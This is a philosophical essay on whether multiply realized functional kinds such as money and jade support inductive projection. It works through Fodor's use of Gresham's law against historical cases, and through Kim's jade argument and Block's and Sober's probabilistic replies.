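# Whether multiply realized kinds support inductive projection

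## Money, and the claim that functional kinds have laws of their own

Projection is inference from observed members of a class to unobserved ones. A cook who has boiled a hundred eggs projects when she expects the next one to set. Philosophers of science disagree about whether projection works over classes such as money, pain and eyes, whose members do the same job by quite different physical means. The dispute took its present shape when Jerry Fodor argued in *Special Sciences* (1974) that such classes have laws of their own, which physics cannot replace. Jaegwon Kim answered that a class with mixed mechanisms is only an either-or list, so findings about some items on it are no evidence about the rest. Much ordinary reasoning depends on who is right, since researchers often draw conclusions about one system from another that works differently, for example about patients from mice or about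 machines from people.

Money is a convenient first case because a silver coin and a cheque are clearly different physically, and economists have a famous generalization about money, Gresham's law. Fodor used this law as an example, and it can be checked against the historical record.

### Green, grue and the trouble with induction

Favourable instances do not always support a prediction. Nelson Goodman, who gave the problem its modern form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), observed that a piece of copper that conducts electricity gives some reason to expect that other pieces will, while a man in a lecture room who is a third son gives no reason to expect that the other men there are third sons. Both generalizations have the same logical form and a true instance, but only the one about copper is supported by its instance. Goodman called a generalization projectible if its instances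 support it in this way.

His better-known example concerns emeralds. Call a thing *grue* if it is green and examined before the year 2100, or blue and not examined before then. (Goodman left the date open.) Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have exactly the same supporting instances. But an emerald first dug up in 2101 should be green according to the first generalization and blue according to the second. Everybody expects green, and the instances alone cannot explain why.

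Goodman argued that the date and the "or" in the definition of "grue" don't explain why it can't be projected, because whether a predicate needs them depends on the vocabulary one starts from. Something is *bleen* if it is examined before 2100 and blue, or else not so examined and green. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date and an "or" to define "green" as "examined before 2100 and grue, or else not so examined and bleen". Goodman instead distinguished the predicates by their past use. People have successfully projected "green" many times, but nobody has ever projected "grue".

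That identifies which predicates to trust but doesn't explain why they deserve it. For emeralds, the reason is chemical. An emerald is a beryl crystal coloured by traces of chromium or vanadium, and the date on which somebody first looks at it makes no difference to its chemistry. Ruth Millikan, a philosopher of biology and language, calls this kind of reason the ground of induction, meaning whatever it is in the world that makes the members of a class resemble one another, so that projection over them succeeds.

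### Coins, cigarettes and other realizers

A kind is a class whose members share, for a reason, enough properties to support generalizations. Marion Godman (2014), in *The Special Science Dilemma and How Culture Solves It*, returns to a contrast John Stuart Mill drew in 1843. Horses share a great many properties besides those by which people recognise them, and no doubt many more that nobody has found. The only property white horses share that other horses lack is being white, so *horse* names a kind but *white horse* does not.

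Whether something belongs to a functional kind depends on its typical causes and effects, not on what it is made of. Money is a clear example. Francesco Guala's *Social Kinds* repeats the classic definition of money as whatever serves as a medium of exchange, a store of value and a unit of account. The thing or mechanism that fills such a role in a given system is its realizer. In medieval Florence the realizer was a gold coin, and in revolutionary France, for a few years, it was a printed note. In the Second World War prison camps that Radford described in *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* (1945), having been a prisoner himself, it was the cigarette. When different kinds of realizer fill the same role in different systems, philosophers call this multiple realization.

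The idea entered philosophy through debates about the mind. In the 1950s identity theorists held that sensations are brain processes, much as water is H₂O. Thomas Polger (2024) recounts in *Multiple Realizability* that Hilary Putnam was the first to object, in 1967, that the same mental state probably occurs in creatures with very different brains. In a passage on pain reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, Putnam argued that identity theorists must name one physical-chemical state that the brains of mammals, reptiles and mollusks can all be in, and that no physically possible creature without pain could be in. He allowed that parallel evolution might have produced such a state everywhere in the universe, but thought this an ambitious hypothesis. His alternative was functionalism, which defines a mental state by its relations to inputs,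 outputs and other states, rather like a step in a program that different machines can run. Polger gives memory as an example from present-day biology, since people remember using the hippocampus and bees using a very different structure, the mushroom bodies.

### One law above, many below

Putnam's argument concerned minds. Fodor extended it to every special science, meaning any science other than fundamental physics, and aimed it at the doctrine that all true theories must in the long run reduce to physical ones. He began by spelling out what a reduction would take. Let economics contain the law

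S₁x → S₂x

which one may read as "S₁ situations bring about S₂ situations". To reduce it one needs a physical law, P₁x → P₂x, and also two bridge laws, which tie the terms of the one science to those of the other:

S₁x ⇄ P₁x  and  S₂x ⇄ P₂x

Bridge laws let one replace each economic term with its physical counterpart and so derive the economic law from the physical one. Because each bridge law, written with a double arrow, is itself a law, it must match a kind with a kind and hold in every physically possible case, not only in those that actually occur.

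Monetary exchange can take the place of S₁. Fodor's examples include exchanging strings of wampum (the shell beads that served as money in colonial North America), exchanging dollar bills, and signing a cheque. He accepted that each of these is a physical event, and token physicalism, as he called this modest doctrine, requires only that. A token is a single item and a type is a sort of item. For example, the string 1 1 2, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, contains three tokens of two types. Reduction also requires that payments as a type match a physical type, but the only physical description that covers them all is a long list with "or" between the entries, which Fodor called "wildly disjunctive". If it did coincide with a physical kind, he wrote, that would be "an accident on a cosmic scale". Even a complete list of every payment made by the end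 of history would not help, because a bridge law would also have to cover the monies that people might have had.

Whether the list counts as a kind depends, by Fodor's criterion, on whether it figures in laws, since the kinds of a science are roughly the classes that figure in its laws. Many things have at some time been moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but there is no law about things so moved, so they do not form a kind. Fodor admitted that "law" and "kind" depend on each other here and that he knew no way out of the circle. Goodman's emerald example raises much the same problem.

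There is a way to try to build a physical law out of the list. If each entry on the left has its own law, so that P₁ brings about one physical result and P₂ another, then surely it is also a law that P₁-or-P₂ brings about the one result or the other. Fodor denied it with an example. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and a law that friction causes heat. It is true, but no law, that sunlight-on-plants-or-friction causes carbohydrates-or-heat. One can see why in terms of projection: a botanist who has watched a thousand leaves make sugar has learned nothing about what will happen when somebody next strikes a match. (Kim later turned this concession against him. If the list cannot be projected, and money is nothing over and above the items on the list, it is hard to see how money can be.)

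What remains is a looser picture of how the sciences fit together. Above stands one law, and below it a bundle of unconnected ones:

Economics: S₁ → S₂

Physics: P₁ → P₁\*, P₂ → P₂\*, … Pₙ → Pₙ\*

Every instance of S₁ is an instance of one of the Ps, and every instance of S₂ is an instance of one of the starred Ps. The lower-level laws explain, case by case, how events come to conform to the higher-level law, but no single physical law corresponds to it as a whole.

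Fodor thought that this picture also explains why laws in economics and psychology have exceptions while those of basic physics, he assumed, have none. On the strict model of reduction, exceptionless physical laws and exceptionless bridge laws would yield an exceptionless economics. On the looser model, an exception arises whenever S₁ has some realizer that no physical law connects to any realizer of S₂. The economic regularity then fails even though no physical law is violated. One could remove the exceptions by recognising as many kinds of monetary system as there are physical sorts of money, but then economics would have no generalizations.

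Fodor closed by challenging the reductionist's assumption that things of different physical kinds can have no projectible description in common. Any two things, however different physically, share indefinitely many properties, and he saw no reason why some of these should not be lawfully related to one another. The challenge is fair, but it explains very little, because it leaves open why some shared properties project and others do not. Many are trivial. A gold florin and a cigarette, for example, may both have been within three miles of the Eiffel Tower. Godman makes a similar complaint about the appeal to laws with exceptions, arguing that if they are laws and not accidents, there must still be some reason to trust them.

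### Gresham's law in silver, shells, paper and tobacco

Fodor assumed that Gresham's law is true only for the sake of argument, and said that any other true generalization of economics would do as well. The example is still worth checking, because if the law held only for metal coins, it would not be an example of a law over many realizers.

Gresham's law is popularly stated as "bad money drives out good." According to the economist George Selgin's *Gresham's Law*, the Scottish economist Henry Dunning Macleod named it in 1858 after Sir Thomas Gresham, who had explained to Elizabeth I on her accession in 1558 that England's fine gold had gone abroad because her predecessors had debased the silver coinage. *The Tale of Gresham's Law* (Dutu, Nosal and Rocheteau 2005) illustrates the mechanism with two silver coins. Coin B contains 90 per cent as much silver as coin A, but the government orders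 that each shall buy one dollar's worth of goods. Anyone who melts an A and takes the metal to the mint gets 1/0.90, or about 1.11, coins of type B. Nobody who knows this will spend an A, so people melt or hoard the heavy coins and the light ones stay in circulation.

Something very similar happened with tobacco in Radford's camps, which held between 1,200 and 2,500 prisoners. The men received rations from the Germans and parcels from the Red Cross, and within about a month of their capture they were quoting most prices in cigarettes. Some brands smoked better than others, but in payment "a cigarette was a cigarette", so buyers paid with the poor brands and smoked the good ones, and Churchman's No. 1 cigarettes rarely reached the camp shop. Then the Red Cross began to issue pipe tobacco in place of some cigarettes. An ounce exchanged at the standard rate of 25 cigarettes, but a careful man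 could roll 30 from it. Prisoners with machine-made cigarettes broke them open and re-rolled the tobacco, and machine-made cigarettes almost disappeared from trade. The gain of 30 over 25 corresponds to the extra light coins at the mint.

It happened with wampum too, which is a useful check because wampum is on Fodor's list. An official record of 1641 from the Dutch colony of New Netherland, quoted by the American think tank AIER, includes a complaint that people were paying in rough, unpolished beads that cost half as much elsewhere, while the good polished wampum was "wholly put out of sight or exported". The authorities responded by no longer valuing the two equally. According to a University of Notre Dame account, the legal rate had been four beads to the stiver, a small Dutch coin. In April 1641 the colony barred unpolished beads for the month of May, except for paying taxes, where they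 had to be strung and were valued at six to the stiver. In 1650 it lowered the value of poorly made strung beads again, to eight to the stiver.

Other episodes vary the material and also the freedom that people had to set their own rate between two monies.

| Monies | The rate between them | What happened | Account in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence, from 1252: the gold florin and other coins | Traders were virtually free to set it | The florin stayed in circulation | Dutu and colleagues |
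| America, 1775: paper bills of the Continental Congress and metal coin | Congress branded anyone who refused the bills at face value an enemy of the country | Open trading of metal coin stopped | Selgin |
| France, 1790s: paper assignats and silver écus | Face value, on pain of death | Paper displaced silver, and gold as well | Dutu and colleagues |
| California after the gold rush: gold coins of rival private mints | Anyone could discount or refuse a coin | The better coins won and less reputable mints failed | Selgin |
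| California in the "greenback" era: federal paper dollars and gold | Local authorities would not enforce the federal rate | Both circulated, the paper at a discount | Selgin |
| United States, from 1965: old silver quarters and cheaper new ones | The same face value | The silver quarters soon disappeared | Dutu and colleagues |

Good money disappears from circulation where something holds it at par with bad money, and keeps circulating where people can price the two separately. There are enough exceptions that some economists would rather not call this a "law". Rolnick and Weber (1983), in *Gresham's Law or Gresham's Fallacy*, found "no convincing explanations and many overlooked exceptions". They proposed that the outcome depends on the cost of using a coin at a price other than its face value. Small change that the mint undervalues tends to disappear because haggling over a premium on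 a penny isn't worth the trouble, while large coins go on circulating at a premium. Selgin (1996), in *Salvaging Gresham's Law*, replied that the law is sound if restricted to places with coercive legal tender rules. There buyer and seller are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a situation in which each does best by a choice that leaves both worse off. The buyer offers bad coin because the seller must accept it at face value, and the seller, expecting bad coin, prices the goods to match.

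The camp does not quite fit Selgin's version, because the good brands went out of use as money although nobody punished a man for asking a premium on them. It fits Rolnick and Weber better, since a single cigarette is very small change. The camp also had a second money that can serve as a comparison. The prisoners' shop and restaurant issued a paper currency, the Bully Mark, fully backed by food. At first one Bully Mark was worth one cigarette and the two circulated side by side. In August 1944 supplies of food parcels and cigarettes halved. The paper fell to four-fifths of a cigarette and then lower, until nobody outside the restaurant would take it. Here the less wanted money lost acceptance among the same men, and the difference is that the rate between paper and cigarettes was free to move. Much the same thing began to happen among the cigarettes once hand-rolled ones became too uneven,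 as men examined each one and refused the thin ones or demanded something extra.

The generalization that survives is narrower than the proverb. When law, habit or ignorance holds two monies at one rate, and one of them is worth more in some other use, people spend the worse and keep the better. This covers silver, shells, paper and tobacco without mentioning any of them, which supports Fodor, but it does not cover money in general. Dutu and colleagues think that Gresham's law mostly no longer applies to modern currencies, since notes and bank deposits have no worth as material and nobody can melt them. Something like the old effect returns where a government penalises the use of a sounder foreign currency, as Cuba has done with the dollar. Fodor went too far when he called the physical make-up of the instances "entirely irrelevant" to the truth and the degree of confirmation of such a generalization,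 because whether a money has another use, as tobacco does, depends on what it consists of.

Gresham's law and other regularities of money held in the prisoner-of-war camp Radford described, where cigarettes served as currency. Prices soared when several hundred thousand cigarettes arrived within a fortnight and sank again as the stock ran down, as a monetary economist would expect of any currency. Public notice boards brought scattered prices together. Some regularities, though, depended on the currency being tobacco. Radford thought that heavy air raids nearby probably pushed prices down because the men then wanted to smoke more of the currency, an effect we would not expect with banknotes.

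Guala argues that generalizations carry over from one form of money to another because money has several functions that can clash. A good medium of exchange has to be a reliable store of value. When two currencies have the same official value but different material values, people spend the one whose material is worth less and save the other. This prediction also assumes that people prefer more to less and save for later. Guala considers the objection, which he finds in Millikan, that people share these dispositions because they belong to a single species. He accepts this but gives common descent an indirect role. It explains why the same principles of behaviour hold everywhere, and those principles, together with the clash of functions, explain Gresham's law.

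Money is a mild case of multiple realization, because the things people pay with vary enormously, while the people who decide whether to spend or keep them vary much less. A critic of Fodor could say that Gresham's law projects from silver to tobacco because the same human mechanism is at work in both cases. When the mechanism that produces the behaviour itself varies, as it may between pain in a mammal and pain in an octopus, there is no guarantee of a similar common mechanism to support projection.

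### Must the kinds be natural?

Todorović and Bregant (2025), in *Sacrificing Natural Kinds*, challenge a different part of Fodor's argument. They object that he assumed without argument that the predicates of the special sciences pick out natural kinds, classes that mark divisions in the world independent of human interests. They trace the assumption to an older view on which a theory is a set of sentences whose terms name real things. On the view that has largely replaced it, a theory is a family of models, each of which matches the world in certain respects. Physicists reason with ideal gases and frictionless planes, which do not exist, so a predicate can be useful in science without picking out a natural kind. Todorović and Bregant borrow Michael Devitt's example of a "grugru", which is anything that is an acid, a river or a bachelor, to show that things can exist even though the way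 they are grouped is arbitrary.

Gresham's law then becomes a model that fits the world under particular background conditions, and it has exceptions because those conditions don't always hold. Finding them requires chemistry, psychology and history as well as economics, which Todorović and Bregant take to show that the sciences are less disunited than Fodor believed. Much of this agrees with the findings of Selgin and of Dutu and colleagues, since the law does depend on conditions, some of which concern the money's material.

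Todorović and Bregant overreach, however, on the example itself. They say that Gresham's law would almost certainly fail for any currency except metal, on the ground that nobody can melt and recast shells, plastic or paper, and they conclude that metal is its single realizer and its multiple realization an illusion. But Radford's prisoners recast cigarettes. Nobody recast wampum, yet the good beads still disappeared into hiding or abroad, as French silver did when the rival money was paper. People can profit from an undervalued money by hoarding, exporting or smoking it, as well as by melting it. Todorović and Bregant also charge Fodor with leaving the exceptions to special-science laws unexplained, although he devoted several pages to explaining them.

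Their larger proposal does not settle the question of projection. Even if we stop calling money a natural kind, an economist who knew only about clipped silver could have predicted that Radford's prisoners would rarely trade their Churchman's No. 1s. A chemist who has found that some grugrus corrode zinc has no reason to expect the same of other grugrus, such as rivers or bachelors. Money is not arbitrary in the way that grugru is, and that difference needs explaining whatever we call the class.

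### Three claims that cannot all be true

Marion Godman puts the problem in its sharpest form, as three claims that many philosophers find attractive one at a time:

1. At least some kinds in the special sciences, such as pain, are both projectible and multiply realized.
2. A kind is projectible only if a single physical kind realizes it.
3. A kind is multiply realized only if diverse physical kinds realize it.

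These three claims cannot all be true. Followers of Fodor, who hold that everything is physical but that the special sciences do not reduce to physics, are committed to the first. They can hardly give up the third, which is close to a definition, so they must reject the second. But Godman insists that they are not entitled to reject it until they can say what, other than a uniform mechanism, makes a kind projectible. The history of money looks like evidence against the second claim, though a defender can appeal to the psychology shared by the people who spend it.

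Godman also sets a harder test. A class that supports only one generalization is of little use to science, so, in the spirit of Mill's example of horses, she asks for kinds whose members are alike in several respects, including some that nobody has yet checked. The prison camp case suggests that money passes this test, at least among human beings. Her own candidates are traditions and bodies of folk wisdom, whose instances resemble one another because people copy them.

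The same question arises for arguments by analogy, in which one reasons from a familiar system (the source) to a less familiar one (the target), often because the two do the same thing by different means. If Godman's second claim is true, a similarity in function does not justify further inferences from source to target until one shows that the same mechanism is at work in both. If the claim is false, such inferences may be sound, but only to the extent that some other ground for induction supports them.

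## Jade, and the charge that a mixed kind cannot be projected

Kim's *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992) is the best-known defence of the view that only a single physical kind can support projection. Its central example is jade. Jewellers use that name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different chemical compositions. People carved jade for thousands of years before chemists told the two apart in the nineteenth century.

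Kim agreed with Fodor that a "wildly disjunctive" list is not a kind, but complained that the phrase names the problem without explaining it. He argued that such lists are not kinds because they are not projectible, and he made the same objection to Fodor's functional kinds.

### A million green stones

Kim considers the generalization

(L) Jade is green.

Because jade is either jadeite or nephrite, (L) is equivalent to two narrower generalizations taken together:

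(L₁) Jadeite is green.

(L₂) Nephrite is green.

(L) still looks like a law, and it supports counterfactuals. If the pebble in your hand were jade, it would be jadeite or nephrite, and both are green by law. But a law should also be projectible. Kim contrasts laws with claims like "All the coins in my pocket are copper", which on the usual view we can establish only by checking every coin.

Suppose we go back over the records and find that all the millions of green stones people have examined were jadeite. Kim thinks that we would, and should, stop regarding (L) as well confirmed. The stones are excellent evidence for (L₁) but irrelevant to (L₂). Yet each one is a positive instance of (L), since it is green jade. Kim's explanation is that jade is "a true disjunctive kind", made by joining two kinds that each figure in laws into a class that does not.

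He adds a second argument to show that the "or" is involved in the failure. It follows here, with copper and rubber in place of his letters.

1. People have tested many pieces of copper, and all of them conduct electricity, so "all copper conducts" is well confirmed.
2. Every piece of copper is also a thing that is copper or rubber. If we may project over such a class, "everything that is copper or rubber conducts" is well confirmed too.
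3. It follows from that generalization that all rubber conducts.
4. Whatever follows from a well-confirmed statement is itself well confirmed.
5. So tests on copper have confirmed that all rubber conducts.

Anything could take the place of rubber in this example, which would make confirmation absurdly easy. Kim therefore concludes that we are not generally entitled to project over a class joined by "or".

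But any class can be split in two. Every emerald is either African or non-African, and nobody thinks this undermines "all emeralds are green." Kim answers that "African or non-African emerald" is just a clumsy name for a perfectly good kind, emerald. An "or" in a description is a problem only when the things it joins lack the similarity we expect among members of one kind. We believe that African and other emeralds have that similarity and that jadeite and nephrite do not.

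Much depends on what makes two kinds heterogeneous. In a footnote, Kim suggests that two kinds are heterogeneous with respect to each other just when their disjunction is not a kind. This definition doesn't tell us which classes to project over, since a kind in his sense must already be projectible. He gives a better answer in the body of the paper. Many important properties of minerals depend on their microstructure, and chemists group samples by microstructure, so we should rely on their classes. Kim allows that English speakers share a concept of jade, with criteria such as colour and hardness, but he denies that it picks out a kind in nature. Anyone who wants a theory of jade can use the theories of jadeite and nephrite together.

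### The argument in probabilities

The argument's force is easier to see with numbers. Suppose "all jadeite is green" and "all nephrite is green" are independent and each has a probability of 0.5. The probability that both are true, and hence that all jade is green, is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Suppose somebody then examines a great many pieces of jadeite and finds them all green, which raises the probability of the jadeite claim to 0.99. The probability that all jade is green rises to 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, but the nephrite claim stays at 0.5 because the two claims are independent.

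So the green jadeites do confirm "jade is green" in one sense, since they nearly double its probability. But all of the gain comes from the jadeite half. No amount of jadeite can raise the probability of "jade is green" above 0.5, because jadeite gives no evidence about the colour of nephrite.

Whether Kim's step 4 is true depends on what "confirmed" means. If it means "made more probable", the step is false. The jadeites made "jade is green" more probable, but they did not make the nephrite claim more probable, even though it follows from "jade is green". Kim notes that he does not rely on this version of the step. If "well confirmed" means "highly probable", the step is a theorem, since no statement is more probable than what follows from it. But then step 2 fails, because if the claims about copper and rubber are independent, tests on copper cannot make "everything that is copper or rubber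 conducts" more probable than "all rubber conducts" was at the start. Ned Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, guards against the same confusion by requiring that the evidence for a generalization bear on all of it.

The jadeite and nephrite claims need not be independent. Suppose instead that the nephrite claim has a probability of 0.8 if the jadeite claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Its initial probability is still 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. When the green jadeites raise the probability of the jadeite claim to 0.99, the probability of the nephrite claim rises to 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.794, although nobody has examined any nephrite. (This assumes that the jadeites are evidence about nephrite only through the jadeite claim.) In general, the increase for the nephrite claim equals the increase for the jadeite claim multiplied by the difference between the two conditional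 probabilities, here 0.49 × 0.6 = 0.294.

| Nephrite claim, if the jadeite claim is true | Nephrite claim, if the jadeite claim is false | Nephrite claim after the jadeite evidence | "All jade is green" after the jadeite evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.549 | 0.545 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.794 | 0.792 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.980 |

Kim in effect puts jade in the row with no gap and emeralds in the row with the widest gap. Both classes can be described using "or", so that cannot be what separates them.

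Elliott Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, also argues that a law can contain "or". Water at a certain pressure boils if the temperature exceeds 100°C. One can write that law as a list, on which water boils at 101°C or at 102°C and so on, and nobody objects. Sober grants that water boils by the same process at every temperature on the list, whereas the realizers of a functional kind work in different ways, but he does not see why this difference would stop a list from appearing in a law. Being disjunctive is a feature of sentences, and the same fact can be stated with or without "or", as the definitions of "grue" and "bleen" show. Fodor had warned that if we let disjunctions into laws, we would no longer understand what a kind is. Sober compares this warning to Pascal's wager, because it gives a reason to think a belief would be useful, not a reason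 to think it is true.

One of Sober's points helps Kim, however. If we know that a functional property and the list of its realizers go together as a matter of natural law, then on any probabilistic account that takes this into account, evidence for one is equally evidence for the other. Fodor therefore cannot treat the functional kind as projectible and the list as unprojectible. But if there is good reason for a gap between the conditional probabilities, both are projectible.

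The dispute is therefore about what would justify the gap. Probability theory can't settle that, since all four rows of the table are consistent. For Gresham's law, the justification was that people who spend silver and people who spend tobacco have much the same habits. Kim's argument succeeds against any functional kind for which nobody can give such a reason.

### Arthritis, lupus and sleeping pills

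Block restates the argument with a medical example. Suppose doctors have recorded 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis whose symptoms ibuprofen relieved, and no contrary cases. Each of these patients also belongs to the class of people who have either rheumatoid arthritis or lupus, a disease picked at random. If that class were projectible, the records would support the claim that ibuprofen helps people in it, and therefore that it helps people with lupus. But the records contain no information about lupus. Block calls the result ridiculous and concludes, with Kim, that the class is not projectible.

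Lupus, like rheumatoid arthritis, is an autoimmune disease that often inflames the joints, and doctors prescribe drugs of ibuprofen's class for the pain. A doctor who knew that ibuprofen works by reducing inflammation would have had some reason to expect it to help with lupus before seeing a single lupus patient. The same doctor would have had almost no reason to expect it to help with glaucoma. "Arthritis or lupus" and "arthritis or glaucoma" are equally disjunctive, and the 50,000 records are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the doctor knows about the diseases.

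Block's other example is closer to the functional kinds that Fodor had in mind. A substance is dormitive if it has some property that causes sleep in whoever swallows it. Secobarbital and diazepam (Valium) are both dormitive but chemically different. Block supposes for simplicity that no other sleeping drugs are possible. Being dormitive is then the same as being secobarbital or diazepam, even if the definition mentions only the effect. A laboratory tests samples of dormitive drugs and finds that every one causes cancer. If all the samples were secobarbital, then by Kim's reasoning the laboratory has no reason to expect diazepam to cause cancer too.

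Kim extends the conclusion to functional kinds in general. Either the list of realizers is a kind, and Fodor loses his objection to reducing the functional kind to it, or the list is not a kind, and neither is the functional kind. Kim prefers the second alternative, which he applies to pain and supports with a further argument about causal powers. Fodor published a reply in 1997.

Block thinks the argument overstates the case even for sleeping pills. If two drugs both cause sleep, that is some reason to expect them to be alike in another way. Artificially produced sleep might itself cause cancer, for instance, and then both drugs would. This support is tiny compared with the support that tests on some secobarbital give to a claim about all secobarbital, but it isn't zero.

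The pharmacology of secobarbital and diazepam suggests that Block could have claimed more. Both drugs strengthen the effect of the chemical messenger GABA at the same type of receptor in the brain, although they bind to it at different places. A doctor who had seen that secobarbital slows people's reactions, becomes more dangerous with alcohol and can lead to dependence would have been right to suspect the same of diazepam. The doctor would have been wrong to expect the same overdose risk, because secobarbital taken alone kills far more readily. It would also have been wrong to suspect dependence with ramelteon, a later sleeping pill that acts on melatonin receptors. Causing sleep is a weak guide to a drug's other effects, but two drugs that cause it through the same receptor are likely to have much more in common.

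### From jadeite to nephrite

Block makes the same reply about jade itself. He asks whether a million samples of green jadeite would give us no reason at all to think that the first piece of nephrite will be green. People classify both as jade largely by their appearance, and there must be limits on what can look like that. Block doubts, for example, that anything made out of water could. Those limits are likely to bring other similarities. He adds that any real resemblance between two things makes another resemblance a little more likely, but admits that it may be impossible to explain "real resemblance" without already using the idea of a heterogeneous disjunction or of projectibility. He agrees with Kim that the shared appearance gives little reason to expect deep similarities.

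Jade is not always green. Nephrite can be white, like the "mutton-fat" jade long prized in China, and jadeite can be white, violet or black. The colour of both minerals depends mostly on small amounts of iron or chromium that replace other atoms, so it varies from stone to stone. (L₁) and (L₂) are therefore false, as well as (L). This does not undermine Kim's reasoning, which needs only a generalization that might have been a law, but properties other than colour make a better test.

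| Property | Jadeite | Nephrite |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Sodium aluminium silicate | Calcium, magnesium and iron silicate, with hydroxyl |
| Mineral group | Pyroxene (single silicate chains) | Amphibole (double silicate chains) |
| Texture | Mostly interlocking grains | Matted fibres |
| Hardness on the Mohs scale | 6.5 to 7 | 6 to 6.5 |
| Density relative to water | 3.24 to 3.43 | 2.90 to 3.10 |
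| Refractive index | About 1.65 to 1.69 | About 1.61 to 1.63 |
| Colours | White, many greens, bluish, violet, black | White, greens, yellow, brown, grey, black |

Someone who had handled only jadeite could correctly conclude that all jade is harder than window glass, which has a Mohs hardness of about 5.5. But they would be wrong to conclude that all jade is at least 3.2 times as dense as water. Nephrite is always less dense than that, so a jeweller can tell the two minerals apart by weighing them in water. They would also be wrong to expect that nephrite can be violet. Their prediction of nephrite's refractive index would be close, but a gemmologist with a refractometer could tell that it was wrong.

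Some of these successes have little to do with jade. Many silicate minerals are harder than glass, so one could have predicted the hardness of nephrite almost as well from feldspar. Toughness is a more significant similarity. Both stones have interlocking grains or fibres that make them hard to break, so carvers can cut thin and intricate shapes from them. Chinese craftsmen valued jade for its hardness, its durability and the note it gives when struck, and they found similar qualities in Burmese jadeite when it reached their workshops. The two minerals share these qualities partly because people gave the name "jade" only to stones that had them. Kim's top row is therefore too pessimistic about toughness.

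However, the name does not guarantee that the next stone called jade will be like the others. Block imagines that we might find a third kind of stone with all the superficial properties of jade and accept it as jade. Something similar happened in Taiwan, where dealers sell a dark green to black stone as Taiwan black jade. Miners found it during a jade boom in the 1960s and 1970s, and in the 2010s researchers identified it as a new type of serpentine, which is neither jadeite nor nephrite. "Jade is harder than window glass" holds for jadeite and nephrite but not for this stone, which has a hardness of only 4.5 and did not have to be harder than glass to be called jade.

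Block concludes that being a kind is relative and comes in degrees. Whether jade is a kind depends on which property one wants to project, and how much of a kind it is depends on how strongly the evidence carries over. Following Donald Davidson, he also argues that hypotheses, not single properties, are projectible. In his example, an "emerire" is an emerald if discovered before a certain date and a sapphire otherwise. "All emerires are grue" is arguably projectible even though "all emeralds are grue" is not. The example is shaky, because green emeralds are no evidence that sapphires are blue. Jade supports the point better, since hardness above that of glass carries over from jadeite to nephrite but density above 3.2 does not, although the class is the same. Block also proposes which features of a functional kind should carry over, but this proposal needs a case with a history of selection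 or design, such as the eye.

### Would a random sample help?

The sample in Kim's story is badly biased. If half the world's jade were nephrite, ten pieces picked at random would all be jadeite only about once in 1,024 tries. Even if only one piece in twenty were nephrite, the chance of finding none in a random hundred would be less than 1 per cent. So if millions of stones include no nephrite, either nephrite is extraordinarily rare or people collected the stones in places, or for reasons, that left it out. The fault may lie with the collecting rather than with jade as a class.

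Suppose the assistant draws 100 pieces at random from all the jade in the world and finds them all green. If 3 per cent or more of jade were some other colour, the chance of drawing only green pieces would be below 5 per cent. So the assistant may infer, with 95 per cent confidence, that more than 97 per cent of jade is green, without assuming anything about its chemistry. Pollsters reason in the same way from a thousand voters to millions, though people vote as they do for many different reasons. The method works even for Kim's pocketful of coins, since coins drawn at random tell us something about the ones still in the pocket.

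Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of science, built a general account on this contrast in a chapter called *Induction, Samples, and Kinds*. According to Slater and Borghini's summary in *Lessons from the Scientific Butchery*, he holds that philosophers have failed to distinguish two forms of inductive inference. The first relies on a dependence between properties, such as the dependence of a mineral's density on its composition and crystal structure. In this form, it matters a great deal whether the class is a natural kind, but the number of samples is in principle irrelevant, because one well-studied specimen may be enough. The second relies on having a broad, random sample, and the naturalness of the kind plays no significant role in it.

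He treats "grue" as a sampling fault, an observation selection effect, meaning a distortion caused by how the observations were made. *Counterfactuals and Grue* places him among philosophers who explain the fault by asking what would have been true if things had been different. If nobody had observed a certain green emerald, it would still have been green, but it would not have been grue. Observing the emerald therefore affects whether it is grue, so a sample of observed emeralds is too biased to be evidence about whether the rest are grue. In Kim's story the bias enters earlier, when something about the collecting lets in jadeite and keeps out nephrite, and not because looking at a stone changes its colour.

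Ordinary reasoners seem to be sensitive to how a sample was selected. Hayes and Navarro (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, report four experiments in which people saw identical samples produced by different selection rules. People generalized a new property more narrowly under one rule than under another, as a Bayesian model of the task had predicted.

A random sample of all jade would therefore confirm "jade is green", at least as a claim about nearly all the jade there is. But bias cannot fully explain what goes wrong in Kim's story. If every emerald anyone had examined came from an African mine, the sample would be just as biased, yet we would still confidently expect Colombian emeralds to be green. A biased sample is harmless when there is a strong dependence between the observed and unobserved cases. We need a random sample only when there is no such dependence.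 Kim can also accept what the random sample shows. It includes some nephrite, so it supports (L₁) and (L₂) separately, without using evidence about one mineral to support a claim about the other.

There is a further limit to what random sampling can do for a mixed class, and a calculation of Sober's brings it out. Let P be a functional property with two possible realizers, A₁ and A₂, and let Q be some effect. Then

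Pr(Q | P) = Pr(Q | A₁) × Pr(A₁ | P) + Pr(Q | A₂) × Pr(A₂ | P).

The probability at the higher level is an average of the probabilities for the realizers, weighted by how common each one is. Sober imagines that cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, one more potent than the other. Smokers' overall risk of cancer then depends on how many cigarettes contain each. In a footnote he doubts that such an average is a law if laws must hold at all times, since the mixture can change.

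An estimate of how much jade is green holds only for the mixture of jadeite and nephrite from which the sample came. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of jadeite and 50 per cent of nephrite is green. In a shop where 80 per cent of the jade is jadeite, 82 per cent of the jade is green. In a museum of old Chinese carvings, where 95 per cent of the pieces are nephrite, the figure is 52 per cent. A random sample from the shop is therefore a reliable guide to the rest of the shop but a poor guide to the museum. By contrast, a jadeite crystal measured in the shop has almost exactly the same density as one in the museum.

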